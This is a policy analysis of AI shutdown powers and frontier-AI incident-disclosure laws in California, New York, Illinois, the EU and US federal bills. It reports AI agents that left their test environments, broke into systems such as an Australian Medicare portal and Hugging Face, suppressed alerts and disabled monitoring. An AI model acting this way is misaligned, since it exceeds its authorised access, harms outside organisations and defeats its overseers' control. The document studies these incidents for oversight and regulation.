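Some of the harm would last longer than the outage. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that unpredictable interruptions push customers towards Chinese models, and CEPA expects allied governments to remember how suddenly they lost access. Both are predictions, and neither source estimates how large the loss would be.

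### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

Suppose that a shutdown costs C, that the danger would cause harm H, that the chance of the danger being real is p, and that a shutdown would prevent the harm with probability s. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pH. Shutting down costs C for certain, and the harm still happens if the danger is real and the shutdown fails, so the expected cost is C + p(1 − s)H. Shutting down is cheaper when

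p > C ÷ (sH).

With C at $1 billion, H at $100 billion and s at one half, the threshold is

1 ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 2 per cent.

At exactly that threshold, 49 of every 50 shutdowns would be unnecessary, and the harm prevented by the one necessary shutdown would on average equal the cost of all 50. A single alarm from Anthropic's cyber tests, with about a 4 per cent chance of being real, would be above the threshold, but one from ordinary traffic would be far below it, at the 0.1 per cent calculated earlier.

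Backup models lower C because customers lose less. Narrower restrictions lower it further, but they may be less likely to work. The costs and probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Response | Cost | Chance of preventing the harm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | $1 billion | 50% | 2% |
| Full shutdown, with backup models ready | $200 million | 50% | 0.4% |
| Suspending the agent's accounts and tools | $50 million | 30% | 0.17% |

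The option of a cheap restriction also raises the value of p needed to justify a full shutdown. In this example, a full shutdown without backups costs $950 million more than the restriction and adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. The extra cost is worthwhile only if p exceeds 0.95 ÷ (0.2 × 100), or 4.75 per cent. If p is between 0.17 and 4.75 per cent, the authority should restrict the agent and leave the model running. With backup models ready, the upper limit falls to 0.75 per cent.

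Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, describes his bill's approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The calculation supports that order when the evidence is weak, but if the evidence is strong and the agent is fast, trying the restriction first could use up the time in which a shutdown would have worked.

Delay can still be worthwhile if it brings better information. With a 4 per cent alarm, an immediate full shutdown has an expected net benefit of $1 billion. Waiting for the second independent monitor from the earlier example would avoid nearly all the unnecessary shutdowns, so it would be better still as long as the delay did not reduce s from 50 per cent to below about 29 per cent.

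The rule is less helpful when nobody knows p. There is no record of how often a new kind of behaviour leads to disaster, and if experts' estimates range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the rule can support either acting or waiting, depending on which estimate is used. The value of s is also a guess, particularly for a system that might resist shutdown.

When harm is irreversible, H may be so large that almost any alarm would justify a shutdown. If H were $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, the threshold would fall to 0.002 per cent, or one in 50,000. The rule would then allow up to about 50,000 mistaken shutdowns for each real danger caught. In practice, the operator would disconnect the monitor long before there were that many.

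There is still good reason to prefer a short pause in a doubtful case, because a company can restore a paused service but cannot recall weights that have spread. But a pause can also do permanent harm, for example if a patient dies because a hospital's systems stopped. Hospitals and emergency services would need a working backup before the shutdown, or an exemption from it.

### Could attackers use the switch?

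A shutdown mechanism could also cause the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent. The Washington Examiner article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), written by lawyers and technologists, argues that a mandatory switch would create new dangers for infrastructure critical to the US economy. They would prefer rules on testing, secure design and resilience.

An attacker could try to misuse a shutdown switch by stealing the credentials of the staff who operate it, forging a government order, or making a harmless model look dangerous so that its developer shuts it down. The third method requires no access to the switch, and it would work best against an automatic shutdown that no person checks. According to Reason, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because critics had a similar worry, that it would create a single point of failure.

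The best reply is that developers already hold such controls. Axios reports that AI companies are building their own emergency brakes, and in June Anthropic disabled two models for every customer on the day it received the order. An intruder who gained control of those systems could presumably have done the same. Lieu's bill leaves the controls with the company, so most of this risk exists whether or not Congress passes it. The bill would add a channel for government orders, which a company could protect by checking each order's digital signature and calling the department back on a known number.

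This reply does not work for switches that do not exist yet. The British proposal would have put shutdown equipment in data centres, where a dishonest employee might get access to it. A chip-licensing scheme would be a much larger target, since an attacker who kept the licence issuer offline for long enough would stop every licensed chip.

### Political misuse

A government could also use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes, and some observers suspect that this happened in June. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought to limit the Pentagon's use of its models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that a White House spokesperson, defending the government's actions, called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that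 Hegseth celebrated the June order and that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

The government's account is different. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an unnamed official who called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". According to CEPA, Anthropic says the government never genuinely asked it to cooperate.

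Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because the Commerce Department published no finding. Rasser argues that the process was inadequate even if the technical case was sound. Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, found the jailbreak, and its chief executive reported it to the Treasury Secretary. Without an independent check, a company could get a rival's product withdrawn by exaggerating a flaw.

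Rasser and the Atlantic Council both propose legal limits on emergency orders. Some would have made more difference in June than others.

| Safeguard | What it would require | Likely effect on the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Written finding (Atlantic Council) | Evidence of broad, continuing harm, sent to Congress within 48 hours | Congressional committees would have had the evidence by 14 June |
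| Time limit (Atlantic Council) | Expiry after 30 days without new evidence | None, because the department lifted the controls after 18 days |
| Independent validation (Rasser) | An emergency review within 72 hours, before a temporary order | Reviewers would have checked Amazon's claim by about 15 June |
| Two keyholders (Atlantic Council) | A finding by CAISI before the export-control bureau can act | CAISI would have had to agree first |

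The two keyholders, CAISI and the export-control bureau, are less independent than they look because both belong to the Commerce Department. Rasser notes that the Commerce Secretary can dismiss CAISI's leaders at will, and he wants a review agency with fixed leadership terms and protected funding. It would also need more people than CAISI, which has only about 30 staff. Thubron reports in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* that Lieu's bill requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Being consulted would not give either official a veto.

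Rasser's 72-hour review would suit a disputed jailbreak, but it would be too slow for agents that spread within hours, as those at Hugging Face did. A workable compromise would let one official order an immediate pause, which would end automatically unless an independent body confirmed within three days that it was needed. The courts could then review any longer restriction, as the US bills already allow in different ways.

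### Drills, backups and compensation

Repeated false alarms would make the next shutdown harder to carry out. A data-centre operator that had cut off customers for three false alarms would probably want more evidence the fourth time, and the delay would lower s. If s fell from one half to one quarter, the threshold in the main example would double to 4 per cent. Companies might also stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can trigger enforcement, the Atlantic Council warns.

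Officials also have reason to hesitate because the damage from a mistaken shutdown is easy to see, while few people notice a disaster that was prevented. Clear thresholds agreed in advance would help, because an official could then defend a mistaken shutdown by showing that the evidence had met them.

Regular drills could reduce both the cost and the hesitation. ITPro reports that Kiteworks, a security software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in the problem, but even a much lower figure would be worrying. In a useful drill, the operator would move customers to a backup, stop the model, look for copies still running and restore services in a planned order. The operator would also measure C and how reliably the shutdown works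 on a system that does not resist.

Companies also need to prepare backups. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests that they keep a second model they can switch to immediately. That model should come from a different developer and run in a different data centre, or one order could stop both. The company must also make sure its automatic recovery system does not restart the model it has just shut down.

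Compensation would change who pays for a mistaken shutdown without reducing the total cost to society. An operator would obey more readily if the government promised to cover its other tenants' losses, and officials who had to pay for mistakes would have a reason to check the evidence. The payments should go mainly to bystanders, because a developer that could recover its losses even when its own model had caused a real emergency would have less reason to prevent the next one.

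## What must frontier developers disclose?

An official deciding whether to order a shutdown needs evidence, and the developer usually holds most of it. Disclosure laws require the developer to share some of it. In December 2026, the European Union and California had such laws in force, New York and Illinois had laws due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and several federal bills were before Congress.

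### Four kinds of disclosure

These laws combine four duties, and each should tell an outsider something different about how a model behaves.

A safety framework lists a company's promises and doesn't describe how any particular model has behaved. It becomes useful later, when outsiders can check whether the company kept those promises.

A report on each new model describes the developer's tests and their results. It covers the model's behaviour before release, when few customers have used it. A model that is never released may not get a report. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, and a reporting duty that begins at release would not have required OpenAI to disclose this.

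An incident report describes something a system did, often outside a test. It is the most useful of the four for a shutdown if the law defines an incident broadly enough and sets a short reporting deadline.

Opening a company's records to auditors or officials lets them check whether its other disclosures are true. An auditor who read OpenAI's incident records could have found the 27 June decision to let the cyber test continue. A framework or model report would not normally mention such a decision.

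### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) a year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires disclosure but not a shutdown capability. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the important duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

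The law covers catastrophic risk, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The FRONTIER Act later used the same threshold, and almost the same wording, to define catastrophic risk for its emergency orders.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its danger thresholds, reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, protects unreleased weights, and deals with models that get around oversight during internal use. The company chooses the thresholds itself. It can also weaken the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. For example, a company could remove a promise to pause from its framework, like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026, but would have to say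 why.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model. A smaller developer's report has to contain little more than product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Only large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, so a smaller developer can comply without publishing any safety test results.

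A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Unlike the transparency report, this duty could cover a model like GPT-6.1 Astra before release. But the state receives only a summary, and only if the company has made an assessment.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

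- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

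The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The injury conditions exclude many incidents. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, for example, the developer would not have to report it under the first heading until someone was hurt. By then the thief could be running the model on hidden servers.

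Members of the public can report incidents too, but they cannot read the developers' reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. Developers can redact their published frameworks and model reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the unredacted text for five years.

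The law also forbids retaliation against employees who tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with its directors every quarter. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an agent leaving its sandbox would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

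Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. This makes a company's promises enforceable, but also gives it a reason to promise less. The law sets no fine for smaller developers, though they must also report incidents.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

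New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The period starts when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, so a company cannot wait for its investigation to finish. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which keeps them confidential and will publish anonymised information annually from 2028.

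The office can also make rules, for instance to require follow-up reports after an incident. Those reports could matter more than the deadline, because a first report within 72 hours will often be incomplete. Large developers must also register with the office. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file, and requires the office to publish a list of companies that have filed.

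Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and incident reporting begins in January 2027, according to Carahsoft, a supplier of software to governments. The duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In 2027, Illinois officials will therefore receive incident reports but have no audits to check them against.

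As in New York, developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The period begins when they learn enough facts to reasonably believe that it occurred, so a company could not escape the deadline by failing to draw the obvious conclusion. The report goes to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the state Attorney General. The company must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, which would let investigators see what an auditor knew before a disaster.

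### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act applies to more models. It has no revenue condition, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, so officials can hear about a model while it is still in training.

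Providers of these models must test them, keep them secure, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

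The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail to the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. When the Commission listed the first signatories, Meta had refused and xAI had signed only the safety chapter.

Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. It also submits a report on each model, normally before release, and usually has independent outside evaluators test the model. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and reports only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. EU officials should therefore learn more than Californian officials, but the public may learn less than it would under SB 53.

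The Code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents. A company has two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the company. A breach is more likely than a death to be still in progress when the report arrives, which may explain its shorter deadline.

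| Law | Who has the fullest duties | Deadline for reporting an incident | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same revenue threshold | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
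| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same revenue threshold | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, in force | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

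For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation equals about ten minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers and audits

The FRONTIER Act would create federal versions of all four duties. The US House of Representatives text of July 2026 sets out three tiers of increasing duties.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
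|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each released model; report incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish a framework, have a yearly compliance audit, assess risks from internal use, register |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

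Using development spending as a threshold would cover some companies that the states treat as small. A new company that had spent $2 billion on AI and earned only $100 million would be "large" under the federal bill but not in California. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue and a modest AI budget would be "large" in California but not under the federal bill.

The bill provides for a yearly audit of whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The bill also has a licensed organisation assess whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. If a company's framework allowed staff to continue a test after an alert like the one on 27 June, the auditor might find nothing wrong, while the licensed organisation could report a serious weakness.

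The licensed organisation would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it found that an earlier favourable judgement no longer held, it would have seven days to send a further report. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment after an incident. Within 30 days of receiving a regular report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and officials could challenge excessive redactions.

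A model meets the bill's standard if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill gives no method for comparing the two, so two competent assessors could examine the same model and disagree. The organisations would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, though they could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

The bill defines an incident much more broadly than SB 53 does. It drops the requirement for death or injury, so a theft of model weights or a loss of control would count by itself. The developer would have to report within 72 hours to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. State attorneys general could also ask to receive the reports, but the public would see only anonymised information in an annual report to Congress.

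### What would happen to state law?

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would override state disclosure laws only where they impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers, and California might argue that SB 53's obligations are not new. The sponsors clearly meant to override SB 53, since a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names it, along with the RAISE Act and SB 315, as the kind of law the clause targets.

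The bill's ban on state rules has no delayed start date, but the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its system for receiving incident reports, and developers would have a year to publish frameworks. For up to six months after the bill became law, developers might not have to report ordinary incidents to any American authority.

The ban would also have no end date. Trahan and Obernolte's earlier discussion draft, from June, covered more areas of AI policy and would have overridden state laws on AI development for only three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

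Trahan's rewrite of November 2026 would reverse much of this by keeping stricter state laws. According to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, it would also require more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. Doing so became more realistic after the November elections gave her party majorities in both houses from January.

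States have already found a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reports. California can designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own and let developers comply with that instead. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar arrangement in Illinois that also covers audits. A company could then file one federal report, and the state rule would apply again if the federal one were weakened.

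### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, has also sponsored the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous behaviour or capabilities. The Secretary would decide which models the law covers, based on what they can do rather than only on how much computing power went into them.

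The bill comes closest to requiring reports of the behaviour that shutdown proposals are meant to address. Developers would have to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems, even if no one was harmed. They would also have to report newly discovered abilities, such as a significant capacity to speed up cyberattacks, and serious near misses in which luck rather than the company's safeguards prevented harm.

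Behaviour in a test is exempt only if a test designed to provoke it was its sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. This exemption is narrower than the AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for "other structured testing", and a developer would struggle to rely on it if an agent had broken into a real company.

In return, the government could not use a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except for breaking the reporting law itself, and nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in court. Officials could still act on a report to reduce a danger. These protections should encourage candour, but an agency that learned of a reckless practice from a report would need independent evidence before it could punish the company.

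The reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. The Secretary would tell congressional leaders and several committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of imminent or continuing serious harm. Fines could reach $2 million a day.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

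The external auditor is the part most relevant to disclosure. An auditor could tell a company's board about a dangerous practice that staff had kept from it, but outsiders would learn of it only if someone shared the findings.

### One break-in under each law

Suppose that at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027, a large American developer discovers that an unreleased model has left its test environment and entered another company's systems with stolen passwords. Nobody is hurt, the weights stay where they are, and the damage is far below $1 billion. The table treats the two federal bills as if Congress had passed them and their reporting systems were running, with state law still in force.

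| Rule | Must the developer report it? | To whom? | By when? | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not, unless the model deceived its developer | Office of Emergency Services | 16 March | At most through anonymised annual figures |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably not, for the same reason | Department of Financial Services | 9 am on 4 March | At most through anonymised annual figures |
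| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not, for the same reason | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 9 am on 4 March | At most through anonymised annual figures |
| EU AI Act and Code | Doubtful while the model is unreleased | AI Office | 6 March | Not normally |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Probably, as a loss of control | Under Secretary of Commerce | 9 am on 4 March | At most through anonymised annual figures |
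| AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed | Probably, as unauthorised access | Secretary of Commerce | 8 March, or sooner if the danger continues | No |
| White House accord | No legal duty | Nobody | No deadline | Only if the company chooses |

In California, the lack of injury rules out two of the four kinds of incident, and the small amount of damage probably rules out a third, which is based on catastrophic harm. The fourth kind is deception. If the model had falsified its logs to hide the break-in, the developer might have to report it, but only if the deception also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the developer could reasonably dispute. The break-in might still appear in the developer's next quarterly summary on internal use, which the public would not see.

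The answers for New York and Illinois depend on both states defining an incident as California does. Both probably do. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that Illinois modelled its law on California's, and New York amended its law to match California's more closely. If either state defined an incident more broadly, its 72-hour deadline would apply.

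The EU's duties mainly concern models that a provider has put on the European market, so they probably don't cover a model used only internally. They could apply if a released model took part in an incident, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the Hugging Face breach. A company that had signed the Code would then have a strong reason to treat the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach and report it within five days.

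The two proposed federal laws could have made a difference in the summer of 2026. If the reporting period had started with OpenAI's alert of 27 June, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have required one by 4 July.

OpenAI could have argued that neither deadline applied, because its staff could still stop the test and the agents had not yet broken into another company. That argument would have been much weaker after 5 July, when responders found the takeover of the package store. Counting from that date, a 72-hour report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the intrusion began, and a seven-day report on 12 July, the day after it began.

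Neither SB 53 nor the two federal bills require a developer to warn an organisation whose systems its model has entered. Even a timely report might not have reached Hugging Face, which would still have had to detect the intrusion itself or wait for an official to notify it.

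## Does disclosure bring dangerous behaviour to light?

In 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems. The public learned of most of these breaches weeks or months later, from the developers, the victims or the press. None of the breaches is known to have become public because of a disclosure law.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read internal files and settings, and left a small test file behind.

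The breach did little damage. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and file names, and that the portal held no individual medical or financial records. But the Australian public did not hear about it for 14 weeks.

| Australian date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
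| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

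OpenAI found the breach in a review of old agent runs that it began after the Hugging Face incident. It said it spent the four weeks between recording the breach and sending the email "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have given the victims partial information much sooner. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

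The government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The agency then rated the incident as low-impact, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office knew. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained about OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why government systems had not detected the intrusion, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

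Officials also worried that OpenAI would make a public announcement before they were ready. The agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. A victim can have good reasons to want silence, such as needing time to repair the flaw, but a duty to warn victims would not necessarily inform anyone else. Much of this timeline is public only because a senator requested the documents and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of them in parliament on 23 November.

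On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents. The company promised to report incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If the 12 business days had started on 12 August, the Medicare report would have been due on 28 August, nearly four weeks before the Australian announcement. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides how much investigation an incident needs.

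### Anthropic's and Google's disclosures

Anthropic announced in July, without a legal demand, that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations since April. It had reviewed its cyber tests after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face breach, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). One company's voluntary disclosure therefore led to another's, which is an argument for publishing incidents even when the victims already know.

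Google's case is less well documented. A Ukrainian news report on the OpenAI breach in Australia mentions that Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cyber test in May. Google confirmed the breaches in September, after a press report.

| Breach | When it happened | When the public learned | What led to the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | September | OpenAI chose to tell the victim, and the Australian government told the public |
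| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | July | Anthropic's choice, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Three companies (Google) | May | September | A press report, which Google then confirmed |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own systems much sooner, three days after the intrusion ended, but it could do so only because it had detected the attack. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies disclosed some other breakouts only after independent researchers had found them.

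The disclosure laws in force that summer mostly did not cover breaches like these, which happened in tests and hurt nobody. A company may have filed a confidential report in California, but based on the published facts, it probably did not have to.

OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would clearly fit that description. The Medicare breach is a less certain fit, because lawyers could dispute whether internal file names and unpublished statistics are confidential enough.

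### Has anyone enforced the laws?

No penalty under SB 53, California's disclosure law, had become public by early December 2026. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that state officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill.

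The clearest public allegation of a breach of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as high-risk for cyberattacks, without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The Attorney General has taken no public action on the allegation. The dispute shows a weakness in legally enforcing a company's own promises, since the company wrote the wording that a court would have to interpret.

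California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, did act on the summer's breaches. In September he subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance law, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because California's unfair competition law also covers practices that break other statutes.

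The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number doesn't measure how serious the incidents were, but it came from an official investigation, and no disclosure law had required OpenAI to publish it.

Even the investigation has had limited success. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. His office said the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

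OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published. In October it reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta cited this report in his complaint. He had good reason to cite it, but other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would reduce that incentive by stopping officials from using a company's reports against it in court.

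Other authorities have produced little that the public can see.

- **California's emergency office.** It runs a confidential portal for incident reports and risk summaries, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but had published neither. Its annual reports begin only in 2027. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the Attorney General must then also start publishing anonymised information about whistleblowers' reports.
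- **The European Commission.** No request for information from a developer, and no fine, under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had become public.
- **The Federal Trade Commission.** Reuters reported on 30 September that an official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. No findings had followed in public.
- **Florida.** The state's Attorney General asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing frontier work without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

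The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted much of this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group objected that the law had no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Congress may scrutinise AI companies more closely from January, since Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to examine how they disclose safety incidents.

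### How companies score against their promises

Researchers have checked companies' documents more systematically than regulators have. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score the public conduct of 16 companies against eight promises from 2023. The average score was just over half overall but 17 per cent on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero.

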